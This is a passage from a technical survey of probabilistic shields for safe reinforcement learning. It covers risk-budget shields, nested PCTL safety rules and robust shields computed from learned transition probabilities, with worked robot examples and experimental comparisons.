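| Power management, random, 0.05 | 0.131 | 0 / 80% | 0.131 / 100% | 0.005 / 83% | 0.006 / 84% | 0.037 / 99% |
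| Corridor, greedy, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 / 2% | 0 / 2% | 0.100 / 20% | 0.100 / 20% | 0 / 2% |
| Small drone task, greedy, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% | 0.200 / 66% | 0.054 / 24% |
| Small drone task, random, 0.2 | 0.962 | 0 / 72% | 0.052 / 84% | 0 / 72% | 0 / 72% | 0.027 / 81% |
| Large drone task, greedy, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% | 0.200 / 74% | 0 / 16% |

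With the greedy agent in power management, the online shield cut the risk from 0.479 to 0.047 and still let through more choices than the absolute shield, by seven percentage points. This gain in permissiveness was much larger in the drone tasks. The online shields were nearly as permissive as the offline ones in most cases, so a designer can do without a log.

The additive shield, which limits how far an action's risk may exceed the minimal risk, sometimes did better, although it gives no guarantee. In the large drone task, it kept the greedy agent within the threshold of 0.2 and allowed 92 percent of the agent's choices. With the random agent in the same task, the risk was 0.101, above the threshold of 0.05.

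Whether memory helps depends on the agent and the model. The memoryless shield was little better than the absolute one for the greedy agent in both drone tasks, but it was the most permissive safe shield for the random agent in power management. The random agent's log was of little use to the shields that distinguish histories, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a long history.

Even a good safe shield interferes with some safe agents, as expected from the theorem. In the corridor with a threshold of 0.2, the greedy agent's own risk was 0.125, so it needed no shield. The offline shield still changed about 3 percent of its choices, and the online shield changed about 6 percent.

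The optimistic and pessimistic shields were of little practical use. The pessimistic shield behaved almost exactly like the absolute one. In the large drone task, the optimistic shield allowed every choice the random agent made at all three thresholds. The agent reached an unsafe state in about 78 percent of simulated 50-step episodes, even with a threshold of 0.01.

### Data, speed and memory

For most combinations of model and agent, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps, but it needed more steps for the greedy agent in the small drone task.

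With the greedy agent and a threshold of 0.2, the absolute shield answered between 2,200 and 2,900 queries per second, depending on the model. The offline shields answered 1,600 to 2,300 and the online shields 700 to 1,800. The shields built from data are slower because they solve a small linear program to check whether a proposal is a mixture of permitted choices. The online shields also spend time on updates, and long episodes slow them further. In the small drone task, the rate fell from 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes.

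The online and offline shields added between 40 and 432 megabytes to the simulation's memory use, compared with at most about 10 for the absolute shield. The small drone task needed more memory than the large one because the list grows with the number of different histories, not directly with the number of states. In power management, removing the memory of past steps reduced the offline shield from 391 megabytes to 27.

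These tests used trained agents, and the offline shields were built from the same agents' behaviour. An agent that is still learning changes its choices and so produces histories that are not on the list. The shield would then fall back to the safest actions more often than in the table. The results also show how many choices the shield allows, but not how much reward the agents still earn. Blocking a few choices may matter a great deal if those choices lead to the goal.

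## Shields that keep a budget of risk

The shields of Heck and colleagues rely on assumptions about branches that the run does not take. The 2025 shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which works on MDPs with known probabilities, avoids such assumptions because the agent declares in advance how it will divide the acceptable risk between the branches.

### Dividing the budget

The shield tracks a risk budget b, the maximum probability of a violation still allowed from the current state on. Initially, b equals the safety threshold ν. At every step, the agent proposes a distribution v over actions and declares a budget σ(s′) for each possible next state s′. If the shield accepts the proposal and the run moves to s′, σ(s′) becomes the new value of b.

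The shield accepts a proposal if it meets two conditions:

- Every share σ(s′) is at least β(s′), where β is an inductive upper bound on the minimal risk, or the minimal risk itself.
- The expected share is at most the current budget, so Σ v(a) · P(s, a, s′) · σ(s′) ≤ b, where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′.

The first condition prevents the agent from committing to a lower risk than it can achieve. Because β is 1 in every unsafe state, the condition also gives each of these states a share of 1, so the probability of an immediate violation counts in full. The second condition limits only the average, so the budget may rise on one branch if it falls enough on the others.

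The agent always has at least one acceptable proposal. Because β is inductive, some action a satisfies Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s), and the budget is never below β(s). The agent can therefore propose that action and declare β(s′) as the share of each next state s′.

The robot in the earlier example has to pass two crossings and a gate with a threshold of 0.2. Hurrying at a crossing causes a collision with probability 0.1, and so does passing the gate. If the robot hurries at the first crossing, its share σ for the second must satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · σ ≤ 0.2, so it has at most 0.111 left. Hurrying again would need 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, which is more than it has left, so the shield blocks it. If the robot waits at the first crossing, it keeps the full 0.2 and can hurry at the second.

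The robot can also use a small remaining budget by randomizing. With a budget of 0.111 at the second crossing, it may hurry with a probability of up to 0.12. The shield also handles the coin toss on which the optimistic shield failed. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the first crossing to decide whether to hurry, the condition becomes 0.05 + 0.95 · σ ≤ 0.2, which leaves a budget of 0.158 for the second crossing. Always hurrying there would need 0.19, so the shield rejects that plan but allows hurrying with a probability of up to 0.64.

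### Proofs in both directions

The shield is sound, meaning that any agent whose proposals it accepts has a total risk of at most ν. Let r_h be the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within h steps after a history that ends in state s with budget b. The claim is that r_h ≤ b after every history.

- For h = 0, the probability is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. In an unsafe state the budget is also 1, so the claim holds.
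- Suppose the claim holds for h steps. In a state that is not unsafe, r_{h+1} is the average of the h-step risks after the possible next steps. Each of these risks is at most the share of the state reached, and the average share is at most b. In an unsafe state, both sides are 1.

By induction, r_h ≤ b for every h, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most b, which equals ν at the start.

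The induction does not require a fixed policy, so a learning agent may update its policy during an episode, as long as it keeps the current budget and the shield checks every new proposal.

Conversely, if β is the exact minimal risk, the shield can accept every safe policy. Let the share of each s′ be the policy's true risk there, which is the probability that it will reach an unsafe state if the run continues to s′. The first condition holds because no policy can have a risk below the minimum. In a safe state, the policy's current risk is the average of its risks after the next step, so the expected share equals the current risk. The current risk is at most the initial budget ν because the policy is safe, and it equals the budget at every later step. The expected share therefore never exceeds the budget, and the shield accepts every choice.

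This argument covers policies that depend on the states visited so far but not on past actions, because each next state has one share of the risk budget regardless of the action that led there. Ignoring past actions does not reduce the achievable reward, because rewards depend only on states and any policy can be replaced by one that ignores past actions and produces the same sequences of states with the same probabilities.

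### The assumptions

The method requires a finite model with known transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety, and an inductive bound with β(s₀) ≤ ν. The shield must also observe the current state.

A loose β makes the shield stricter than necessary, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best reward under the shield approaches the best safe reward as β approaches the minimal risk. This result assumes Slater's condition, which means that some policy has a risk strictly below ν. Without it, even a tiny error in β can make the shield impossible to build.

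In their 2026 version for uncertain models, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculate how much reward an imprecise bound can cost. The result also applies to known MDPs. Suppose β exceeds the minimal risk by at most e in any state, and the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B. The loss is then at most

2B · e / (e + ν − β(s₀))

With B = 1, ν = 0.05, β(s₀) = 0.01 and e = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.049. If e is 0.000001 instead, the loss is at most 0.00005.

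Leaving reward-related details out of the safety model can also reduce reward. Suppose a corridor has a collision risk of 0.1, and a robot gains reward by entering it only when a machine at the far end has a fault, which happens one time in ten. If the robot enters only then, its total risk is 0.01. If the safety model omits the machine, the shield has no information about how often the robot will enter, so with a budget of 0.01 it blocks the corridor even when there is a fault. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore prove optimality only for models in which the safety-relevant history determines the full history.

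### The two aisles again

In the earlier two-aisle example, a gate sends the robot left or right with equal probability, and driving on in either aisle ends in a collision. The threshold is 0.5. The minimal risk in each aisle is 0, because the robot can stop, so only the second condition restricts the shares. The robot declares them before the gate opens:

| Share in the left aisle | Share in the right aisle | Expected share | Result |
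|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Accepted: the robot may drive on only in the left aisle |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Accepted: the robot may drive on only in the right aisle |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Accepted: it may drive on with probability 0.5 in either aisle |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Refused |

The accepted declarations (p, 1 − p) correspond exactly to the saturated shields for this example. The designer had to choose p for those shields, but here the agent chooses it and can learn from its rewards which value works best.

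Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call their 2025 shield sound and optimal, meaning that it admits all safe policies and no others. Heck and colleagues proved that a similar-sounding combination is impossible, but both results hold because of how the terms are defined. Heck and colleagues mention the 2025 method only briefly, as a way of training policies that account for their own safety budget, and do not relate it to their theorem.

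The impossibility proof uses two policies that give the shield identical inputs in the left aisle. One drives on in both aisles, the other only in the left. A budget shield receives different inputs from them, because the first policy would have to declare (1, 1) at the gate, while the second can declare (1, 0). The declaration commits the agent for the right aisle too, even if the run never goes there.

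For a budget shield, "admits every safe policy" also has a weaker meaning, which is that each safe policy has some set of declarations the shield accepts. If a robot that drives on only in the left aisle declares (0, 1), the shield stops it there, even though its plan was safe. Strong permissiveness in Heck and colleagues' sense would require the shield to let that robot drive on.

The agent cannot take extra risk by misstating how much it needs. If it declares too little risk for a branch, the shield holds it to that smaller budget, and if it declares too much, the shield refuses the proposal immediately.

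### The price of declarations

The agent has more to learn because the budget becomes part of the state and the shares become part of the action. Both are continuous, so even a grid with 400 cells becomes an infinite model. The agent also has to observe its budget, since the actions allowed in a cell depend on it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that the larger state and action spaces may slow learning. However, the best policy in the extended model needs no memory besides the budget and no randomness beyond the proposed distributions. In the original MDP, the best safe policy may need memory, because later steps are discounted in the reward but not in the risk.

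The extended actions are also awkward for a neural network, which usually chooses from a list of fixed length. For given shares, the distributions that meet the second condition form a region with flat sides, and each corner of the region mixes at most two actions. The number of corners varies with the state, the budget and the shares. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by assigning a corner, or a weighted average of corners, to every ordered pair of actions. The network then always has the same number of options, and a small change in the shares changes the effect of each option only slightly.

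A finished policy cannot run behind this shield unchanged, because it outputs actions but no risk shares. If the policy is small enough, an analyst can compute its true risk in every state and declare those values. The policy did not need a shield if the total is within the threshold. If the total is higher, the shield rejects the declaration at the first step, and someone has to decide where the policy should take less risk.

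A program could fill in the shares by a fixed rule, such as dividing the available risk equally between the branches. The combination would be a shield in Heck and colleagues' sense, and their theorem would apply. In the two-aisle example, an equal division gives each branch 0.5. The shield would therefore interfere with a policy that always drives on in the left aisle and stops in the right one, even though this policy meets the threshold.

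### Tests against learners without a shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues computed β with interval iteration and trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared this agent with ordinary PPO and with two algorithms for learning under constraints, neither of which has a shield. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty during training, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) tries to satisfy the constraints at each policy update.

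| Task | Violation | States in the safety model | Threshold | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Using the fast mode more than 20 times in 40 steps | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| 9 × 9 colour grid | Stepping on a bomb | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| 15 × 15 colour grid | Stepping on a bomb | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Two 20 × 20 bridge grids | Falling into lava | 400 each | 0.01 | 200,000 |
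| Pac-Man-like maze | Meeting the ghost | More than 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In the streaming task, the agent loses a point whenever its data buffer is empty. The fast mode adds a packet with probability 0.9 per step and the slow mode with probability 0.1, while packets leave with probability 0.7. In the four grids, the agent earns one point for reaching a goal, and its moves sometimes go in a random direction.

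The shielded agent stayed within the threshold in every task, both during and after training. Its average return reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1 in all four grids. In the streaming task, where caution reduces reward, its return improved but stayed below zero. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without exact violation rates.

The shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO in most tasks, and much more slowly in the bridge grids. Ordinary PPO immediately found the direct route to the goal in those grids, but that route was too risky. The shielded agent had to find a bridge in one grid and a way around the lava in the other.

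PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the constraints, but neither achieved a good return in every task. In a second test, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.5 to make learning easier for both algorithms. CPO then reached the best policy in the streaming task and the smaller colour grid while staying roughly within the limit, but it took much longer than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either of these tasks. Neither algorithm converged within a million steps in the larger colour grid or the two bridge grids.

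These comparisons favour the shield, which had the exact safety probabilities. The paper also does not compare against another kind of shield, such as a δ-shield. It shows that an agent can learn to make declarations, but these limits mean it does not measure how much reward the agent gains by distributing its own budget.

### Rules about the risk of later situations

Two plans that cause equally many violations meet the same thresholds on total risk, even if one more often brings the agent into a dangerous situation. Designers can limit such situations with probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which allows probabilities inside rules. The statement P≥q(φ) is true in a state if a run from that state satisfies φ with probability at least q under the agent's policy. Because the statement is about a state, it can be part of another rule.

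Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2* (2026), use rules such as

P≥0.9(G P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe))

The inner part, P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe), holds in a state if the agent will avoid all unsafe states from there with probability at least 0.6. The whole rule requires the inner part to hold in every state of the run with probability at least 0.9. States where the inner part fails can be thought of as situations in which a person should take over, so an agent that satisfies the rule has a probability of at least 0.9 of never needing such help.

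Suppose the robot can choose between two routes. On the first, it has a 0.12 probability of entering a blind passage, where it collides half the time, but the route is otherwise safe. The second has one crossing with a collision risk of 0.08.

| Route | Total risk | Probability that the inner part always holds | Meets the nested rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind passage | 0.06 | 0.88 | No |
| Crossing | 0.08 | 0.92 | Yes |

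Simple avoidance favours the blind passage, and any limit on total risk that allows the crossing also allows the passage. The nested rule allows only the crossing. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) contains a similar example that requires a probability of 7/12 for both parts of the rule. The policy that best avoids unsafe states does so with probability 3/4 but satisfies the nested condition with probability only 1/2. Another policy satisfies it with probability 2/3.

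Ohlmann and colleagues prove that some nested rules are equivalent to no flat rule, meaning a rule that doesn't put one probability inside another. The two routes show why. Suppose the robot enters the blind passage with probability 0.16 instead of 0.12, so that both routes have a total risk of 0.08. Suppose also that collisions happen at the same step on both routes and that no label in the model distinguishes the passage. Every sequence of labels then has the same probability on both routes, so no flat rule can separate them. The nested rule can separate them because its inner part holds throughout with probability 0.84 on one route and 0.92 on the other.

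Marking the passage as unsafe would help only if its danger did not depend on how the agent acts. If the robot could cross it safely by driving slowly, the passage would satisfy the inner part under one policy and violate it under another. The set of states to avoid therefore depends on the policy the shield is supposed to check.

In 2025, no general algorithm was known for finding policies with memory that satisfy arbitrary safety rules in PCTL. Ohlmann and colleagues therefore defined a smaller logic, continuing PCTL (CPCTL). It allows "and" and nested probabilities but excludes "next" and "or" between state formulas. Its only temporal operator requires one condition to hold either forever or up to and including a step at which a second condition also holds. "Always" is the special case in which the second condition never holds.

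The shield in *SC2* replaces the single budget with one counter for each probabilistic part of the rule. Each counter is a promised minimum probability of success, whereas a risk budget is a maximum probability of failure. For the example rule, the inner counter promises that the agent will avoid unsafe states, and the outer counter promises that the inner part will always hold. The agent declares both counters for every combination of action and next state, and the shield checks them as follows:

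- In an unsafe state, both counters must be 0.
- In any other state, the inner counter may be at most its expected value after the next step.
- If the inner counter is below 0.6, the outer counter must be 0. Otherwise it may be at most its own expected value after the next step.
- At the start, the outer counter must be at least 0.9.

On the first route, the robot can declare an inner counter of 0.5 and an outer counter of 0 for the blind passage, and 1 for both if it avoids the passage. The expected outer counter is 0.88, so the shield rejects this route. On the second route, both counters are 0 after a collision and 1 otherwise. The expected outer counter is 0.92, so the shield accepts this route.

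One policy must be able to keep all the promises for a state at once. Separate limits for the two counters would not ensure this, since the policy that maximizes one may do badly on the other. The shield therefore needs a set of achievable combinations for each state. Ohlmann and colleagues compute these combinations with a form of value iteration over sets. Within finitely many rounds, it finds a policy that satisfies the rule if some policy would still satisfy it with every threshold raised slightly.

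The algorithm was tested on a 7 × 7 grid where a wall separates two corridors and the floor is more slippery towards the unsafe edges, especially the left edge. To minimize the chance of entering a high-risk state, the robot should use the right corridor and try to stay in the fifth column. This policy has a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe state than one that uses the left corridor.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy under the *SC2* shield satisfies the rule. They also prove that, with the exact achievable sets, the best shielded policy earns as much reward as any policy that satisfies the rule. During learning, a neural network outputs a distribution over actions and the counters for the next states. If this output fails the check, the program mixes it with a known acceptable one until the result passes.

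They trained agents in a streaming task, a colour grid and two Pac-Man-like mazes, with outer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The larger maze had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The published results are reward curves from three to five runs per task, with no comparison to other methods. These curves show that training with nested rules is feasible at this size, but not how much reward an agent gives up compared with a plain limit on total risk.

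## Guarantees when the transition probabilities are learned

A guarantee that holds in the model is only as good as the model's probabilities, and in practice someone has to estimate these from observations. Suppose a robot's wheels slipped in 20 of 1,000 trials. The estimated slip probability is 2 percent, but the true one may be higher. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the distance between an observed frequency and the true probability, gives a margin of

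√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

for n trials and an error probability δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 5.1 percentage points, so the slip probability is at most 7.1 percent with 99 percent confidence.

The difference grows along a path. Suppose the robot takes ten steps along a ledge and falls whenever its wheels slip. With the estimated slip probability of 2 percent, its risk of falling is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. With a slip probability of 7.1 percent, the risk is about 52 percent. A shield built on the estimate with a threshold of 20 percent would let the robot take the ledge, although the data do not rule out a risk more than twice the threshold.

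Part of this gap comes from the formula for the interval. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommends other intervals, including the Clopper–Pearson interval, which excludes a probability only if a count as extreme as the observed one would be very unlikely under it. This interval is especially narrow for probabilities near 0 or 1, where safety engineers most need narrow intervals. For 20 slips in 1,000 trials, it runs from about 1.0 to 3.4 percent, which limits the risk on the ledge to about 30 percent, still above the threshold.

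### A game against an adversary

A robust MDP gives each action in each state a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions instead of a single one. In an interval MDP, the set contains every distribution whose probabilities lie in given intervals. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the model as a game. The agent picks an action, and an adversary, usually called nature, then picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the agent. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, uses the same view to build counterexamples. The recursion for the minimal risk gains a maximum:

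V(s) = 1 if s is unsafe

V(s) = minₐ max Σ P(s′) · V(s′) otherwise, where the maximum runs over all distributions P in 𝒫(s, a)

In the safety game behind absolute shields, the opponent chooses the outcome itself. Here it chooses only the odds, and chance does the rest.

For intervals, the maximum is easy to compute. The program first gives every next state its lower bound. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the riskiest state and filling each one to its upper bound before moving to the next. For example, suppose crossing a lane has three outcomes:

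| Outcome | Risk afterwards | Estimate | Interval | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Back in the lane | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Parking bay | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.70 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.81, which leaves a probability of 0.19 to assign. Of this, 0.06 is assigned to the collision and the other 0.13 to the lane. The risk of crossing is then 0.07 + 0.23 · 0.2 = 0.116, compared with 0.064 under the estimated probabilities.

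This method treats every action in every state separately, which can make it too pessimistic. If worn wheels cause the slips, the slip probability is likely the same everywhere, but the adversary can still choose a high probability where slipping leads towards a drop and a low one where it leads away. A model could link the two probabilities, but Suilen and colleagues report that even evaluating a given policy is then NP-hard in general, at least for discounted rewards.

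### Confidence in the data and risk in the run

A shield can be computed from a learned set of MDPs that contains the true MDP with probability at least c over the data, where c is the confidence level. If the set contains the true MDP, the probability of a violation is at most ν under every policy the shield accepts. This bound therefore holds with confidence c.

Each run has its own chance of a violation, but the designer usually collects the data once, so if the data are misleading, the same faulty shield remains in place for every run. The probability that a given run ends in a violation, counting both causes, is at most (1 − c) + ν. With c = 0.95 and ν = 0.01, this bound is 6 percent, of which 5 points come from the confidence level, so a very small ν does little to lower the bound unless c is also high.

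All the intervals must be correct at once. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities (the union bound), so designers divide the allowed error probability, 1 − c, among the intervals. With c = 0.95 and 10,000 transitions, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.000005. For 1,000 trials, Hoeffding's margin then rises from 5.1 to 8.0 percentage points. With a million transitions, it would be 9.4 points. The margin therefore grows slowly with the size of the model, but every action in every state needs its own trials, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

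Meggendorfer and colleagues use the structure of the model to reduce the number of probabilities they must estimate, so they can divide the allowed error probability among fewer estimates. An action with one possible outcome needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one, because the probabilities add up to 1. The exact probabilities also do not matter where the graph of possible transitions already shows that the risk is 0 or 1. With fewer estimates and better confidence intervals, their method needed up to a hundred times fewer samples.

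### From samples to a shield

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Hamel-De le Court and colleagues construct a shield with this two-layer guarantee. They use a simulator to sample every action in every state of the safety model, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability. Robust value iteration on the product of this model and the rule's automaton then yields an inductive function β, which bounds the minimal risk against every choice of the adversary. At run time the shield keeps a risk budget, as it would with known probabilities, but the expected risk allotted to the next states must stay within that budget even under the worst distributions the intervals allow.

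The earlier soundness proof still applies, because the true distribution cannot give a higher average than the worst one in the set. The shield is also optimal for the learned model. If β is exact, the shield can accept every policy that meets the threshold against all adversaries. It may reject a policy that is safe in the true MDP but unsafe in some other model that fits the data.

The robot with two crossings and a gate shows how data turn into freedom. Hurrying at a crossing and passing the gate each cause a collision with probability 0.1, and the threshold is 0.2. Suppose the observed frequencies are exactly 0.1, and the designer uses Hoeffding intervals with 99 percent confidence each, or 97 percent for all three together:

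| Trials of each | Upper bound | Worst-case risk of waiting twice | Worst-case risk of hurrying once | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.438 | No shield exists |
| 6,600 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.226 | Hurrying at one crossing with probability up to 0.76 |
| 106,000 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.199 | Always hurrying at one crossing |

With exact probabilities, the robot could also always hurry at one crossing, at a risk of 0.19.

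Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best reward under the shield approaches the best safe reward in the true MDP as the learned sets shrink. Apart from the loss caused by an imprecise β, the gap for a finite model is at most

2B · ηH / (κ + ηH)

Here the total reward lies between −B and B, and η is the largest distance between a true distribution and any distribution in its learned set. H bounds the expected number of steps until the run is either permanently safe or has broken the rule, and κ is the margin by which some policy beats the threshold in the worst case. With B = 1, H = 100 and κ = 0.05, an error of η = 0.001 gives a bound of 1.33, which is hardly informative because the total reward can vary by at most 2. Reducing the bound to 0.04 requires η = 0.00001, which takes billions of samples. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges but gives little information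 about how fast.

### Where point estimates broke the threshold

The experiments give a better idea of the speed. They compare the robust shield with a budget shield that treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and with one that has the exact probabilities.

| Task | Rule | Threshold | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast mode at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 | 1,040 |
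| Streaming with a danger level | Keep the level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| 15 × 15 grid | Never step on a bomb | 0.5 | 225 |
| Same grid, longer rule | After a bomb, spend two steps in a row at a medic, starting within ten steps | 0.01 | 4,950 |
| Pac-Man-like maze | Never meet the ghost | 0.05 | 4,624 |
| Same maze, slippery | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

The tests used 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state and a confidence level of 0.95. With small and moderate samples, the shield built on point estimates frequently broke the threshold, although its agents often earned high rewards, for example in the maze. The robust shields stayed within the threshold in the tests. With few samples, they lowered the reward, and in the slippery maze the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to exist. With more samples, the rewards came close to those under the exact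 shield.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained three agents per setting, and each evaluation used only 15 episodes. A policy that breaks the rule in 1 percent of episodes would complete 45 episodes without a violation about 64 percent of the time. Such tests can expose a bad shield, but they are too small to confirm that a policy meets the strict thresholds, so that claim depends on the proof.

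The implementation is also less permissive than the theory. The agent picks a mixture of two actions but does not declare its own risk shares. Instead, the program raises the minimal share of every next state by the same amount, as far as the budget permits. Like the equal division in the two-aisle example, this rules out some safe policies, so the rewards in the experiments may be lower than the theoretical shield would allow.

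### Learning the model behind the shield

A simulator that can be set to any state is not always available. In the adaptive method that Brorholt and colleagues published in August 2026, the agent starts with the graph of possible transitions but no data, and the program counts the transitions that occur during training. After every 1,000 episodes, it re-estimates the intervals and recomputes the shield.

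The shield uses the memoryless rule described earlier, with a limit of 0.05 on each action's worst-case risk over the next 100 steps. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows actions whose risk is within 0.01 of the safest action's. The total risk can therefore exceed 0.05 even with a perfect model. The agent also picks a random action in 5 percent of steps, and it can pick actions the shield would block. The probability of at least one random pick in an episode of 20 steps is 0.64.

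Random exploration is needed because a pessimistic shield cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried. Suppose one route led to a collision in 8 percent of 10,000 trials, and another in none of 5. The 99 percent Hoeffding upper bounds on the collision probability are 9.6 percent for the first and 73 percent for the second. Neither route meets the limit of 5 percent, so the fallback rule permits only the first, and a fully shielded agent would never collect the data that might show that the second is safe. In a task where one aircraft must avoid another, Brorholt and colleagues observed that the shield kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route. They also found that pessimistic shields did not always lead to safer policies than optimistic ones.

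Updating the shield more often did not reliably help either. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions for the final policies:

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft: unsafe episodes | Ant near a predator: unsafe / reward | Gravity well: unsafe / reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% / −10.74 | 0% / −2.32 |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% / −10.46 | 1.9% / 2.95 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% / 5.27 | 3.9% / 8.27 |
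| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% / 6.06 | 8.2% / 12.92 |

Near the gravity well, the final policy of an agent without a shield was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes, so even a rough shield removed most of the danger. A shield with the exact probabilities was about as safe as the default adaptive one (4.5 percent unsafe), but the agent's reward was 19.86 instead of 8.27. This difference in reward is due to the agent not knowing the model.

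The default intervals in these tests have no statistical guarantee. They start wide, and a fixed formula narrows them with each observation. If an interval started at nearly 0 to 1, observing 20 slips in 1,000 trials would reduce it to about 2.0 to 3.0 percent, which is much narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval. Brorholt and colleagues also tried Hoeffding intervals, but these sometimes remained too wide to be useful.

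Even Hoeffding intervals lose their guarantee if the program recomputes them at the same confidence level after each batch of data. Each interval may be wrong, and the error probabilities add up, so with an error probability of 0.1 per update, the union bound guarantees nothing after ten updates. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports this mistake in most earlier work on learning MDPs from repeated samples. It also proves that for some probabilities, the usual intervals are certain to exclude the true value at some point if one keeps recomputing them forever. A designer who collects data until a shield can be built makes the same mistake, because the stopping point depends on how favourable the data look.

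One remedy is to divide the error probability among the updates, for example by giving the i-th update a share proportional to 1/i². Kueffner and colleagues prefer confidence sequences, which are intervals constructed to be correct at all times simultaneously. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. An adaptive shield could use such intervals, but it would also need a rule that limits the total risk and an exploration method that follows this rule.

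### Learning from a fixed dataset

If experiments are too dangerous or expensive, the designer may have only a log of past operation. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) builds a shield from such a log. It computes Hoeffding intervals with a total confidence of 90 percent and blocks every action whose worst-case risk exceeds a limit θ. The rule requires the agent to reach a target without entering an unsafe state first, so never reaching the target also counts as a failure.

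The shield works with safe policy improvement, a family of methods that look for a policy that, with high probability, is at least nearly as good as the one that produced the log. One such method keeps the old policy's probabilities for every action that occurs only a few times in the log and improves the rest. "Safe" here refers to the reward, and if the old policy took dangerous actions in a rarely visited state, the new one will too. The shield removes blocked actions from both policies and spreads the old policy's probability for them equally over the allowed actions.

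With 90 percent confidence, the agent can still keep its future risk within θ after any action the shield allows. This guarantee holds only if every state has such an action. Otherwise the shield falls back on near-safest actions, which the theorem does not cover. Like the adaptive shield, this shield does not account for past risk, so it does not limit total risk.

The experiments used three small benchmarks (26 to 64 states, θ = 0.2) and a maze with two ghosts (about 118,000 states, θ = 0.01). Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times. Shielding helped most when the dataset was small, and it helped the worst runs more than the average. In the maze, the worst 1 percent of runs with a shield scored better than the average run without one at every dataset size. On a slippery lake with holes, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative reward, while the unshielded ones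 did when data were scarce.

These gains probably come more from the graph of possible transitions than from the estimated probabilities. If the maze model has a million transitions, a margin of 0.1 requires about 840 observations of every action in every state. With a small log, most intervals therefore add little to the graph. The shield had the graph from the start, whereas the unshielded learners knew the rewards but had to find the possible transitions in the data.

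More data sometimes made the shielded version of the old policy worse, because as the intervals narrowed, more actions met the fixed limit θ, including some riskier than those allowed before. A limit that suits a small log can therefore be too lenient for a large one.

### Getting data without taking the risk

The three methods obtain their data differently, and this largely determines what they can promise:

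| | Source of data | Risk rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Simulator, any state and action | Budget for the total risk | Total risk at most ν with confidence 0.95 |
| Brorholt and colleagues | The agent's own training | Limit per action, no memory | None on the total risk |
| *Robust Probabilistic Shielding* | Fixed log | Limit per action, no memory | Allowed actions can still meet θ, with confidence 0.9 |

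A simulator lets the designer cause any number of collisions without harm, and it only has to model what matters for safety. However, the confidence level applies only to the simulator's probabilities. More simulated trials will not reveal whether real wheels slip more often than simulated ones.

A log from real operation avoids this problem but covers only what people or earlier controllers did. If no driver ever entered the east corridor while a transporter was near, the interval for that situation stays wide and the shield blocks the corridor. Blocking is the right response, but the shield will keep blocking the corridor even with more data from the same drivers.

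The agent can also collect data while a shield restricts its actions. With a known graph and no observations, the adversary can choose almost any distribution over the possible outcomes, so the robust shield starts out much like an absolute one. A risk threshold ν still allows limited exploration. If the agent has a risk-free alternative, it may try an untested action with probability ν, because the total risk would be at most ν even if that action always ended in a violation. Exploration is slow under this limit, since with ν = 0.01, 10,000 episodes would yield only about 100 trials, and in the worst case all of them would end in a violation.

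### Which transitions are possible at all

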